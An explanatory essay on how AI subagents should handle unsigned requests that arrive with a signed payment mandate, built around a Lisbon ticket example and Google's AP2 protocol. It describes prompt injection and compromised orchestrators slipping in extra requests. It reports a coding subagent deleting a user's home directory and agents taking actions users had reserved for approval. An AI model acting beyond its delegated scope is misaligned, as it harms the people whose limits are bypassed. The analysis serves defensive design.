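# Unsigned Requests That Accompany a Signed Mandate in Chains of AI Agents

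## A valid mandate and a longer request

AI agents are programs that use a language model to take actions, such as searching, filling in forms, sending messages and making payments. Agents also hand work to other agents, and the receiving agent needs a way to tell what the person behind the task has allowed. In 2025 and 2026, payment companies and standards bodies settled on a digitally signed statement of permission that is sent with the request. But an agent can show a genuine permission for one action and, in the same message, ask for other actions that the permission does not name.

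Take a travel booking. Ana signs a statement that lets her AI assistant buy one return ticket to Lisbon from a named seller, for at most 400 euros, until 30 June. The assistant passes the job to a second agent that handles bookings, shows it Ana's signed statement and makes five requests:

- (a) buy the ticket, at 362 euros;
- (b) choose a seat at no charge, which the seller requires before purchase;
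- (c) add travel insurance at 38 euros, which brings the total to exactly 400;
- (d) save Ana's card and passport details for future trips;
- (e) look up hotel prices in Lisbon.

The assistant adds that all of this is in the spirit of what Ana wants. That may be true, but the five requests relate to what she signed in quite different ways.

Ana's signed statement covers the ticket, since the destination, seller and price all match. It does not mention seats, but the seller will not complete the sale until one is chosen. Choosing a seat is therefore an incidental step, meaning one that the signed terms do not name but that is required for an action they do name.

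The insurance is harder to judge. Ana set the limit for a ticket, and insurance is a different purchase. But a check that only compares the total with the limit would allow it, because 362 plus 38 is 400.

Saving the card and passport costs nothing, so the price limit doesn't apply to it. But it would mean that an agent could still pay with Ana's card and book in her name after 30 June, when her permission has run out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, separates lasting memory from lasting authority because an agent that keeps permission to act may use it after policies and circumstances have changed. Ana would not be alone in handing over too much. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards institute, has seen people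 oversharing their credentials with their agents.

Looking up hotel prices spends no money and changes nobody's account. Anyone may do it, so it may not need signed permission, and it may not matter that Ana's statement doesn't mention it.

### Orchestrators, subagents and mandates

Ana is the principal, the person or organization the agents act for. Her assistant is an orchestrator, an AI agent that divides a task and sends requests to other agents. The booking agent is a subagent, which carries out requests from an orchestrator. Zhu and Cai give the example of Magentic-One, a research system in which one orchestrator directs separate agents for web browsing, files, code and the command line.

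Developers divide work this way partly to give each agent only the tools it needs and partly to keep its working text short. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested such an arrangement on web searches in *Lost in Delegation*. Each searching agent started with nothing in its context except the subtask the orchestrator had written for it, and returned only a final answer. This saves computation but leaves the subagent with very little information about how the job began.

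Software computes a digital signature from a text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. If the orchestrator changed Ana's 400 euros to 500, the check would fail. The booking subagent can therefore rely on Ana's statement without trusting the agent that delivered it, but the signature does not cover anything else that agent writes in its message.

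A mandate is a machine-readable statement, signed by the principal, of what an agent may do and within what limits. Two technical proposals illustrate its usual contents. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a mandate identifies the agent by its key and states which parties the agent may deal with, which actions it may take, which actions require fresh human approval, whether it may pass its authority on, and when the mandate expires. *Mandato* (2026) defines the mandate as a record that includes the scope, the period of validity and the rules for delegation, and ends with the principal's signature over all the preceding fields.

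The signed terms are the actions, limits and conditions the signature covers. The verifier is the software or party that checks the signature and compares a requested action with those terms. An add-on request is one that arrives with a valid mandate but concerns an action the signed terms do not name. Requests (b) to (e), including the free seat, are all add-on requests.

### Why agents began to carry mandates

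Online payment systems were built for a person who clicks "buy" on a website. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025 to handle purchases made without that click. The AP2 documentation lists what existing systems cannot establish for such purchases: whether the user authorized the agent to make this particular purchase, whether the request reflects what the user wants or a model's error, and who is accountable if it goes wrong. Google's launch text, quoted in Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce*, described mandates as signed digital contracts that serve as "verifiable proof of a user's instructions".

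The underlying problem, according to *Problem Statement* (Yossif, 2026), is that a person authorizes an agent in advance and is absent, by design, when the agent acts. A login session or an access token shows that the agent received authority at some point in the past, but not that this action, with this price and this seller, falls within the limits the person set. The paper is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, and no working group has adopted it.

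Asking the person again before every action would settle the matter but would defeat the purpose of delegating, since an agent may carry out thousands of actions per authorization. Yossif concludes that the limits set at authorization must be checkable when the agent acts, without the person there.

AP2's *Flow Examples* show this in a purchase. The user approves a set of constraints on a secure screen that no agent controls, then leaves. The agent fills a cart by itself and presents the signed constraints when it pays. Ana has likewise closed the app by the time the booking subagent reads the five requests.

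Several industry bodies took up the idea in 2026. In April the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry association behind passkeys, announced that it would develop standards for agents that act on behalf of users, starting with AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework for payments. Google donated AP2 to the alliance and released a version that added support for purchases with no human present, according to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. Mastercard and the payment platform Antom then ran a live purchase in which an agent bought a cup of coffee and left a record of what the consumer had authorized (The Paypers, *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*). In October EMVCo, which maintains technical specifications for card payments, was working on a way for the parties to a card payment to see what a consumer had authorized an agent to do, according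 to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

These are announcements, drafts and early trials, so we cannot tell from them how many purchases carry a mandate today. They do show that the mandate's purpose is to tie one action, or a bounded set of actions, to something the user signed. It closes the gap that Yossif describes for Ana's ticket, but not for the insurance or the stored passport, even though those requests now accompany a valid signature.

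### Where add-on requests come from

An orchestrator may ask for more than the principal signed for because it has made an honest guess at what the principal wants. It may request insurance because air travelers often buy it, or a hotel room because Ana will need somewhere to sleep. Many such guesses will be right, and an assistant that never anticipated what its user needed would be tiresome to use.

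The context an orchestrator adds can also be badly wrong. Stojanovska and colleagues found that orchestrators often added context to the queries they delegated, and that these additions were frequently incorrect when the question concerned events after the model's training data ended. In one case the task was to find the release year of a book, *The Calamity Club*, but the orchestrator assumed it was a film and sent the search agent to look for a film by that name. These were search tasks with no permissions at stake, so a wrong guess could lead only to a wrong answer, but they show how an orchestrator's assumption can reach a subagent as an instruction.

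*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more damaging case. In July 2026 a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. The paper reports that OpenAI attributes this kind of behaviour to over-eagerness to finish the task and to treating any action as permitted unless someone has clearly forbidden it. Under that reading, Ana's mandate would permit nearly everything, because it lists what the agent may do and contains no prohibitions on insurance or passports.

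Another cause is drift, where the limits on a task weaken or disappear as one agent restates it to the next. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, "one return ticket from this seller, nothing over 400" becomes "book Lisbon for Ana", and a later subagent treats insurance and a hotel as parts of the same job.

Xu and colleagues measured drift with 600 office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions for later approval. The system contained no attacker. A single agent took reserved actions in at most 1% of tasks. With one level of supervising agents above the working agents, the average across five models was 2.7%, and with three levels it was 19.8%.

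Xu and colleagues found that more than seven in ten lost limits disappeared at the first handoff, however deep the hierarchy was. Their explanation is that extra levels mostly add agents that can act on a limit already lost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead assumes that each handoff preserves the principal's intent with the same probability, 1 − ε, so the share lost after k handoffs is 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε at 3%, an illustrative figure, five handoffs lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. Under this formula, only about a third of the losses over three handoffs would occur at the first. Ana's booking has a single handoff between agents, from the orchestrator to the booking subagent, and this evidence suggests that the first handoff is the one to worry about.

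The mandate lets the booking subagent read Ana's limits in their original form, but the subagent still receives the five requests in the orchestrator's words.

The remaining cause is deliberate misuse. An attacker may control the orchestrator or may have steered it through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or an email that the agent reads. The attacker doesn't need to forge anything, because the orchestrator already holds Ana's genuine mandate. The attacker can leave the requests for the ticket, the seat and the hotel search unchanged and add the one valuable request, for the stored card and passport. Xu and colleagues cite a line of earlier research on compromised agents within a team and on injected instructions that spread from agent to agent.

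The subagent usually cannot tell which of these it faces. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a study of how unsafe tasks pass between agents, shows why in its set-up. The agent that receives the task may refuse it, forward it unchanged, or forward it after splitting it up, rewording it or removing context. The agent below sees only the forwarded instruction, without the original task or the sender's reasoning.

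In Ana's case, the same request to "save the card and passport for future trips" could come from an orchestrator trying to save her some typing, one that has lost track of her request for one ticket, or one compromised by a thief. Asking the orchestrator to explain does not help much, because a compromised orchestrator can produce a good reason and one that has drifted will repeat its altered version of the task in good faith. The subagent therefore needs a rule that doesn't depend on knowing the cause.

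### What the subagent should do, and whether the credential misleads it

The booking subagent must decide what to do with requests (b) to (e). If it refuses everything that Ana did not name, it refuses the seat, and she loses the ticket she did sign for. Accepting everything would mean storing her passport only because another agent asked. The subagent could use direct confirmation, asking Ana through a channel that the orchestrator does not control, but doing so for every small step would give her back the work she wanted to delegate. Yossif warns that a system that returns to the principal too rarely has only its fixed limits for protection, while one that returns too often ends up asking for approval of each action.

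The other question is how the valid mandate affects the subagent's judgement. Before it reaches the request for the passport, the subagent has confirmed that the signature is valid and the price is within the limit. Because everything it could verify was in order, the unverified request may look better than it should. Credibility transfer, as the term is used here, is the increase in acceptance of an unverified request that comes from showing a genuine credential for something else.

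Some of that trust is reasonable. A valid mandate is evidence that the orchestrator has a real connection to Ana, which a stranger's message would lack. But a compromised orchestrator holds the same mandate, and the mandate doesn't show whether Ana wants her passport on file. Zhu and Cai point out more generally that authentication can establish an identity without validating the task that comes with it. Experiments can settle whether language models, and the people who approve agents' requests, distinguish the two. The experimenter sends request (d) without a mandate, sends it again in the same words with Ana's genuine mandate for the ticket, and compares how often the receiver agrees.

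## What a signature covers and what delegation can pass on

The orchestrator's message to the booking subagent consists of Ana's mandate m, her signature s, and the text u, which contains the orchestrator's five requests. Ana signed m but has never seen u, because the orchestrator wrote it after she closed the app.

To check the signature, the verifier runs Verify(m, s), which uses the mandate, the signature and Ana's public key to return "valid" or "invalid". The function does not take u as an input, so it returns the same result whatever u contains. The orchestrator could replace "look up hotel prices in Lisbon" with "send a scan of Ana's passport to this address", and the function would still return "valid".

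Probability leads to the same place. A test result is evidence for a claim only if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Take the claim that Ana wants the insurance. For a given m and s, the verifier returns "valid" with probability 1 if she wants it and with probability 1 if she doesn't. The ratio of the two is 1, and multiplying any odds by 1 leaves them unchanged. The check therefore carries no information about u. (That the orchestrator holds a genuine mandate at all is a separate fact, and the best argument for trusting u starts from it.)

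*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a proposal for controlling authority in chains of agents, makes it a rule that messages from other agents, retrieved documents and natural-language instructions of any origin count as data. Authorization comes only from a signed record that the agents cannot edit.

Even for m, the check establishes only that a key is associated with some data. XML Signature 2.0, a document from the web standards body W3C, describes signatures this way and does not specify how keys belong to people or what the data mean. The subagent needs another reason to believe that the key is Ana's, and somebody still has to decide what "one return ticket" includes.

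The signature protects a request only if the request is moved from u into m. For the signature to cover the insurance, Ana would have had to sign a mandate that included it.

The orchestrator's text still has legitimate uses. Ana's mandate permits any return ticket to Lisbon from the named seller for up to 400 euros, so some agent has to pick one. The orchestrator does this when it names the flight at 362 euros in u. It could also use u to narrow the choice, for example by ruling out departures before eight in the morning. It can use u to request things that need no permission from Ana, such as the hotel search, but not to add to what she has permitted.

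One way to apply this is to imagine that u is blank. With only the mandate, the subagent would look for a ticket, reach the seller's checkout, find that it had to choose a seat, and choose a free one. The mandate and the seat requirement on the seller's site justify that choice without any support from the orchestrator. These steps would never have led the subagent to the insurance or the stored passport.

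### When the orchestrator signs the message too

An orchestrator can sign the whole message (m, s, u) with its own key. The subagent can then verify that this orchestrator wrote u and that nobody altered it on the way. This is useful in a dispute because the orchestrator cannot later deny having asked for the passport to be saved.

If the orchestrator signs "Ana wants insurance", the signature proves that the orchestrator made a statement about Ana. The request is still the orchestrator's, not Ana's. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction as Zhu and Cai between knowing who sent a request and knowing that it is authorized.

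The orchestrator's signature would be enough if Ana had signed a full delegation, the broadest of the several types that Ibrahim and Li (2026) distinguish in *Overlaying Governance*. Under full delegation, the agent "speaks for" the user without conditions, so the subagent could treat the orchestrator's request for insurance as Ana's own. Ana instead signed a scoped delegation, which covers only some of the things she could do herself. It is also temporal in Ibrahim and Li's scheme, because it expires on 30 June.

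Much of the disagreement about add-on requests is about which of these a mandate is. An orchestrator that appeals to the spirit of Ana's wishes is in effect claiming to speak for her, but the document it shows only lets it buy one ticket. If the claim were correct, the destination, price limit and date would not limit the orchestrator, since it could set each of them aside by saying that Ana would not mind.

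### Why authority can only shrink along the chain

Suppose the orchestrator issues the booking subagent a mandate of its own, derived from Ana's. Call Ana's mandate m₀, the derived one m₁, and so on down to mₙ for the last agent in the chain. Write Actions(m) for the set of actions that a mandate permits, including the steps without which the agent could not carry them out. Attenuation is the rule that

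Actions(mₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ Actions(m₁) ⊆ Actions(m₀).

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. If insurance is missing from Actions(m₀), it is therefore missing from every set to the left. This holds however long the chain is and however confident a later agent is about what Ana wants.

Muruaga gets this result from the way each new scope is calculated. A scope lists the permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, along with any prohibited combinations of actions. When one agent delegates to another, software outside both agents keeps only the resources, action types and data classes that appear in both the sender's scope and the scope of the receiver's role. It also combines the two lists of prohibitions. Repeating this operation can therefore remove permissions but never add any.

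Suppose the orchestrator's role lets it arrange tickets, hotels and insurance for customers, and Ana's mandate lets it buy a ticket. The intersection of the role and the mandate contains the ticket and whatever buying it requires. The orchestrator can pass on only what is in that intersection, because its broader role does not enlarge what it received from Ana.

The same reasoning applies at the top of the chain, where Ana can delegate only permissions she has. Ibrahim and Li's model grants an agent access only if a chain of delegations leads back to a user who holds the permission, the agent is working in a context where the access is allowed, and the resource is within the scope of the delegation. They build the model around the question of why a given agent may perform a given action on a given resource for a given user. The answer traces back to Ana for the ticket, but only to the orchestrator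 for the stored passport.

Attenuation restricts which actions each agent may take, but not the total across agents. If the orchestrator handed copies of Ana's mandate to two subagents, each copy would satisfy the rule, and Ana might pay for two tickets at 400 euros each. Muruaga proves a stronger property, that the resources an agent can reach within its remaining budget never increase from one agent to the next. The proof requires every agent to inherit the amount already used by the agents above it. A mandate with a price limit likewise needs a running total that all the agents share, and a mandate for one ticket needs a record of whether any agent has already bought it.

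A budget alone would not stop the insurance either, since the total stays within Ana's limit, so only the list of permitted actions excludes it.

That list can only distinguish actions that the mandate format distinguishes. If a format has a single action type called "purchase", then a ticket and an insurance policy from the same seller are the same action, and the intersection keeps both. Muruaga acknowledges that finer action types give tighter enforcement and coarser ones leave more room for unrelated actions. Ibrahim and Li reach a similar limit. To determine whether one scope is narrower than another, the system needs an ordering of scopes, and that ordering depends on the field of work. For example, someone who knows how airlines sell tickets has to specify whether choosing a free seat is part of buying a ticket, because this can't be derived from a general theorem. Current mandate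 protocols differ in how much of this they specify.

Attenuation limits each permission separately. An agent that may read confidential documents and may send email outside the company can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's scopes therefore list prohibited combinations, which the software checks against everything the agents have already done in the session.

### The subagent as a confused deputy

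The booking subagent also has permissions that did not come from Ana, and an unauthorized request can still succeed through them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy says he changed some inessential details.

Tymshare offered its customers a compiler. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user, who had no right to change the billing file, entered its name. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

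Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources and the operating system gave it no way to specify which one it was using for each write. It wrote the statistics with its own authority and should have written the debugging output with the user's.

The booking subagent can get into the same position. Suppose it is allowed to save traveler profiles on the booking platform because many customers want that. The orchestrator cannot write to those profiles, and Ana's mandate does not cover them. If the subagent carries out request (d) anyway, the platform checks the subagent's credentials, finds them valid and stores the passport, all without anyone forging anything. Ana's mandate for the ticket played no part in this, except that it may have made the subagent more willing to agree, which experiments would have to test.

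Surapani and colleagues find the conditions for a confused deputy throughout systems of agents, because the user who asked for the task, the agent that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. They class prompt injection as a variant of this problem, since the agent acts on text from an outside source with the user's authority. They propose checking two records before an agent acts. One shows who passed authority to whom, and the other shows where the content that prompted the action came from. In the stored passport example, the first record contains no permission from Ana for the request, and the second traces the request to the orchestrator.

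Hardy describes several repairs that did not work well. The compiler could have refused certain file names, but some users had good reason to send output to other directories, and the list of sensitive files would never have been complete. A subagent with a list of forbidden requests would have the same problems. Tymshare then added a command that let the compiler specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's. The request to open the billing file would have failed under the user's authority. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and a booking subagent with a thousand customers needs one for each customer as well as its own.

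Hardy preferred a design in which programs hold capabilities. A capability is a token that both identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. The compiler would have held a capability for its statistics file, and each user would have supplied another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to supply, and typing the file's name would have had no effect.

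He traced the fault to the compiler learning which file to write to through one mechanism and getting permission to write through another. The orchestrator's message creates the same split, since the subagent learns what to do from u and what it may do from m. The subagent can rejoin the two by taking each action from the signed terms and stating, when it acts, which term it is relying on. A signed term covers the ticket and, with it, the seat, but no term covers the insurance or the passport. The hotel search falls under the subagent's own authority, like the compiler's statistics, and causes no confusion because the subagent would look up prices for anyone.

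### Earlier cases in email, XML and PDF

People and programs mistook unsigned text for signed text long before there were AI agents. Email is a well-documented case. Under the DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) standard, a mail domain signs the messages it sends. By default the signature covers the whole body of a message, but an optional length tag limits coverage to a stated number of bytes from the start of the body. The tag was meant to keep a signature valid when a mailing list added a footer.

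The domain signed only the beginning of the body, but the reader took the whole message to be signed. *DKIM Signatures* (Crocker, 2011), the text of the standard, warns that an intermediary can add content that serves only the attacker, and that this content may completely replace the original in what the reader sees. The standard advises signers to be extremely wary of the body-length tag (`l=`), which allows such partial signing, and suggests that receiving systems might ignore signatures that use it.

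Engineers had already discussed the problem in *ISSUE* (2007), a thread on the DKIM working group's mailing list. The advice there to signers who worried about appended text was to leave out the length tag and accept the default. The thread also contains an objection that a special rule for such messages in the receiving software would be unnecessary and prone to error. In May 2024, security researchers reported that some Fortune 500 companies were still sending partially signed mail, although it made up a small share of the total.

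Message headers raise the same problem. Crocker points out that software should not assume that every "From" line is signed because one is. A signer can guard against an extra line by signing a statement that there is no other, so that adding one breaks the signature. But this works only for kinds of line that the signer can name in advance, and nobody can name the ones that future standards will define. Similarly, Ana could write "no insurance" into her mandate, but she could not list everything an orchestrator might request. The workable default is therefore to treat anything she did not sign as unsigned.

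*DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), a draft successor to DKIM, removes the option of a partial signature, so every signature depends on the whole body. A system that changes a message on its way must record the change and add its own signature. The recipient can usually undo the recorded changes and check the first signature against the original. A mailing list can still add a footer, but the footer is now attributed to the list. An orchestrator could likewise list its own requests separately and sign them, so that the subagent could tell exactly which instructions are Ana's.

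The second precedent comes from XML, a text format that arranges data in labeled and nested elements. XML signatures can cover selected elements and leave the rest of a document unsigned. In 2005 McIntosh and Austel described an attack now known as signature wrapping. The attacker moves the signed element, unchanged, to a part of the document that the application ignores, and puts a different element where the application expects its instructions. The signature software finds the signed element and reports a valid signature, and the application then acts on the other element. The attack works because the application's developers assumed that it would read the same element the signature software had checked.

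W3C's 2000 draft of the XML Signature standard already had a section titled "Only What is Signed is Secure". Following this principle takes work by the receiver. Microsoft's security guidance tells developers who use XML signatures to verify that the data the application consumes is the data the signature covers. W3C's best-practice guide also advises implementers to authenticate the signature before they run any potentially dangerous operation that the document calls for.

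Signed PDF files had a related weakness. Software can save changes to a PDF by appending them to the file, leaving the earlier bytes unchanged. A signature covers the bytes that existed at the time of signing. Mladenov and colleagues reported in 2019 that several PDF viewers still showed a signature as valid after someone had appended new content, so readers took the page on the screen to be what the signer had signed. Viewers can fix this by comparing the signed bytes with the whole file and telling the reader if anything was added later.

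All three weaknesses arose because one piece of software checked only some of the content, while a person or another program relied on parts it had not checked. None of them required breaking a signature. A subagent makes the same mistake if it verifies the signed mandate m and then acts on the unsigned request u.

The fixes for email, XML and PDF signatures differ in how well they apply to chains of agents. The email fix was for the signer to sign everything, but Ana cannot do that because she has left by the time the orchestrator writes u. The XML fix requires nothing more from the signer, because the receiving application acts only on the part that passed the check. A subagent can do this with any mandate, whatever the orchestrator has added to it. The PDF fix would help a person who has to approve the subagent's actions, since an approval screen could mark which requests Ana signed and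 which were added later.

The precedents settle who wrote the request for insurance, but not how much weight the orchestrator's opinion deserves. A mail reader or PDF viewer usually has no reason to use the unsigned content, whereas Ana's orchestrator works for her and may well be right about what she wants.

### How much evidence the mandate gives

The best argument for honoring add-on requests is consistent with everything above about signatures. A genuine mandate suggests that the orchestrator has a connection to Ana, and an orchestrator with that connection probably knows something about her plans and is trying to help. We can calculate how strong this argument is.

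Suppose that before reading the message, the subagent thinks Ana is as likely to want the insurance as not, so the odds that she wants it are 1 to 1. Two pieces of evidence change those odds.

- The mandate does not mention insurance. People who want it would often have included it, so the silence counts against it. If three in ten of those who want insurance leave it out, and all of those who don't want it leave it out, the silence multiplies the odds by 0.3.
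- The orchestrator asks for it. If orchestrators with a genuine mandate ask for insurance on behalf of 80% of the users who want it and 20% of those who don't, the request multiplies the odds by 4.

The odds are 1 × 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which is a probability of 1.2 / 2.2, or about 55%. The inputs are illustrative. Multiplying them assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know what Ana wants, which would be false if the orchestrator asked for insurance because the mandate left it out.

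The mandate's terms lower the odds, but the orchestrator's possession of it justifies the factor of 4. A stranger's request might warrant a factor of 1, which would make the probability 0.3 / 1.3, or about 23%. On these figures, the genuine credential more than doubles the probability that Ana wants something she did not sign for. It is therefore reasonable for a subagent to become somewhat more inclined to believe the orchestrator, and some of what looks like credibility transfer is sound reasoning.

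This figure is sensitive to how many orchestrators ask for insurance regardless of what the user wants. Suppose one in ten does, perhaps because somebody earns a commission on it. Orchestrators would then ask on behalf of 82% of the users who want insurance and 28% of those who don't. The factor would drop from 4 to about 2.9, and the probability to about 47%. The subagent can't know the actual proportion of such orchestrators.

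Even if Ana were 95% likely to want travel insurance, that would not be an authorization to buy it, because an authorization is something she does and the estimate describes only what she wants. She may want insurance and also want to choose it herself, or to check first whether her credit card already includes it. Even the 55% overstates the support for the actual purchase, since she is less likely to want this policy from this seller for 38 euros than to want insurance in general.

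A second reason is that the orchestrator controls the evidence, because it writes u. Ana's limits are useful because the orchestrator cannot change them by argument. If a high enough estimate could authorize an action, an orchestrator could obtain the authorization by writing a more persuasive message, and a compromised one would have a strong incentive to do so.

Relying on estimates also becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. If an orchestrator makes ten add-on requests and each independently has a 90% chance of Ana's approval, the chance that she would approve all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A subagent that accepted all ten because each was probably fine would probably do at least one thing she objected to.

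The subagent knows little about what Ana stands to gain or lose from the insurance, which is a reason to require a signature rather than weigh the pros and cons itself. It cannot see whether she already has cover, and it started from a five-line message from another agent. Letting it weigh the pros and cons has some force for small, reversible purchases. Insurance for 38 euros is cheap, Ana may be able to cancel it, and going without it could be expensive. On the figures above, refusing also means she misses something she wants slightly more than half the time. But if enough is at stake to justify buying the insurance on a guess, it is worth asking her first.

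The estimate helps in deciding whether to ask Ana. At 55%, asking has a good chance of leading to a purchase she is glad of. At 2%, it would mostly waste her time, and the subagent could skip the request and report that it did.

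## What mandate protocols require a receiver to check

Software can follow the rule "take each action from the signed terms" only if somebody specifies what it should compare and what it should do when the comparison fails. AP2 and several newer proposals specify both. Their verifiers usually reject an action that the signed terms don't support. The proposals differ more on how the principal can still approve the action, and AP2 assigns none of its verification steps to an agent in the booking subagent's position.

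### How AP2 ties a purchase to an approval

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the product and assembles the order. The trusted surface is the screen where the user approves a mandate. The merchant sells the product, the credential provider supplies the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor collects the money.

The specification expects the shopping agent to use a language model and treats it as a potential attacker. It bars language models from the trusted surface and requires every role to validate mandates in deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input. This code only compares fields, so the orchestrator's appeal to the spirit of Ana's wishes cannot change the result.

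AP2 has two types of mandate. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the items in an order, and a Payment Mandate shows the credential provider, the card network and the processor that the agent may pay for them. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines constraints on the merchant and the line items, and its *Payment Mandate* defines others, including constraints on the payee, the payment instrument and the amount. The first version of AP2, from September 2025, used Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates.

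Both types can be open or closed, in the terms of AP2's *Agent Authorization*. An open mandate sets limits for a transaction that the agent has yet to find, while a closed mandate authorizes one particular transaction. A user who is present can sign the closed mandates directly. Ana will be away, so she signs open ones and an agent closes them later. Request (a), the ticket at 362 euros, would go through these steps:

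1. The assistant drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate. The trusted surface shows them to Ana, and she approves them. Both contain the public key of the agent that may use them, and both expire on 30 June.
2. The seller sends the agent a signed checkout, which lists one return ticket at 362 euros.
3. The agent computes a hash of the checkout, a short code that changes if any part of the checkout changes. It puts the hash in a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate and signs both with its own key.
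4. The credential provider receives the closed Payment Mandate together with its open parent. It checks that the open mandate names the key that signed the closed one, that the closed one keeps every value Ana had already fixed, and that all the constraints hold. The payee matches and 362 is below 400, so the provider releases a payment credential.
5. The seller runs the same checks on the Checkout Mandates and compares the hash with the checkout it issued. The order contains the permitted item, so the seller accepts it.
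6. The payment processor checks that the payment credential is valid for this particular checkout and takes the payment.

The hash stops the agent from using an approval for one order to pay for another. If the price in the checkout changed by a cent, the hash would change, and the comparison in step 5 would fail.

The agent drafts the mandates that the user signs. An orchestrator that thought Ana needed insurance could put it in the draft, and the trusted surface would show it to her. If she approved it, insurance would become a signed term. AP2 therefore lets an orchestrator turn a guess into permission, but how well this works depends on how carefully Ana reads the screen.

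Under AP2, Ana can sign with her own key, or the company that provides the agent can sign for her once its trusted surface has obtained her consent. If the company signs, the seller depends on it to keep the agent from accessing its signing key.

If Ana's assistant hands the job to a booking subagent, but her open mandates name the assistant's key, the subagent can read the mandates but cannot close them. It would have to assemble the order and send it back for the assistant to sign. Under AP2, one shopping agent could in principle delegate a mandate to another, but the specification does not define the rules for this.

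Even the ticket might fail in step 5. The mandate in AP2's example permits one model of shoe in one size, with its own product code. Ana wants any return ticket to Lisbon, so her mandate would probably need either a list of fares or a new type of constraint for routes. Developers may define new types, but if a verifier does not recognize a constraint, it must treat that constraint as failed. The seller's software could then refuse a ticket that Ana clearly allowed, and the agent would have to ask her to approve the order directly.

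### The insurance and the stored details under AP2

Request (c) adds insurance at 38 euros, which brings the order to exactly 400 euros. The credential provider checks the request first and would accept it. The Payment Mandate contains the payee, the amount and the hash of the order, but not the items. The seller is the permitted payee, and 400 euros is within the limit of "at most 400".

The provider cannot work out the items from the hash either. AP2 requires the seller to use a type of signature that contains randomness, so nobody can discover an order by hashing likely orders and looking for a match. This protects Ana's privacy, but it also means her bank won't notice the insurance.

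Only the merchant's check can exclude the insurance. If Ana's Checkout Mandate permits only one return ticket as a line item, the merchant should reject an order that includes insurance. But constraints are optional in AP2, so if the assistant's draft limited only the merchant and the amount, the insurance would pass this check too.

The seller also earns money from the insurance, which gives it a reason to be lax. A seller that ignored the constraint would leave evidence, because anyone settling a dispute can compare the signed order with the mandates and receipts. Who should bear the cost is a question for agency law.

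A strict check on line items could also block request (b). If the seller lists the free seat as a separate line at zero euros, a mandate for a ticket alone does not cover that line. Whoever drafts Ana's mandate needs to know how the seller itemizes orders.

When the seller rejects an order, it returns an error code. The code `invalid_mandate` means that the mandate does not approve the requested action, and the attempt ends there. The code `unresolved_constraint` means that the seller could not confirm that the order meets the constraints, and the agent may then ask the user for direct approval. Either code could apply to the insurance. To authorize it, Ana would have to see the actual order, including the insurance, on the trusted surface and sign it.

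An agent might try to avoid this by buying the ticket first and then presenting the same open mandates for the insurance alone. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the verifier rejected the previous attempt. But this rule applies to the shopping agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker, and the merchant's listed steps do not include checking for earlier purchases. A careful merchant or credential provider would have to keep its own record of purchases.

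No step examines request (d), so it neither passes nor fails. AP2 defines mandates only for orders and payments, and saving Ana's passport creates neither. Developers may define other types of mandate, but a new type would help only if the booking platform required it before letting the subagent write to a traveler profile.

AP2 makes the card part of request (d) less dangerous. The payment credential the agent receives should work only for that checkout, so a stored copy would be useless for a later trip. This does not help if the subagent has Ana's actual card number from somewhere else. AP2's mandates provide no similar protection for the passport.

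### Verifiable Intent and three individual drafts

Mastercard and Google published Verifiable Intent in March 2026. Google describes it as an AP2-compatible, tamper-proof log of the agent actions a user authorized. Such a log helps establish afterwards what the user allowed. In that description, Google does not specify whether a receiver must refuse an action the user did not allow or may check with the user.

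PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that a FIDO working group on payments will review both texts, so they may still change. The FIDO Alliance has also asked a separate group on agent authentication to draw clear boundaries between actions that users initiate and those that agents initiate. Add-on requests are a hard case for that group, since an agent initiates them and presents them as the user's.

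Other engineers have sent more general proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, including three from 2026 that cover mandates for any kind of action. All three are individual drafts, which lapse after six months unless the author renews them. They show how their authors think a receiver should behave, but they are not adopted standards, so nobody has to follow them.

Yossif's problem statement requires any solution to fail closed, meaning that a verifier must treat an action as unauthorized unless it can confirm that the action is within the mandate. Yossif also separates hard constraints, which an agent may never cross, from escalating constraints, which return the decision to the principal. Ana could make 400 euros a hard limit and require her approval for any extra sold with the ticket. The draft recommends that solutions support escalation but does not define a mechanism.

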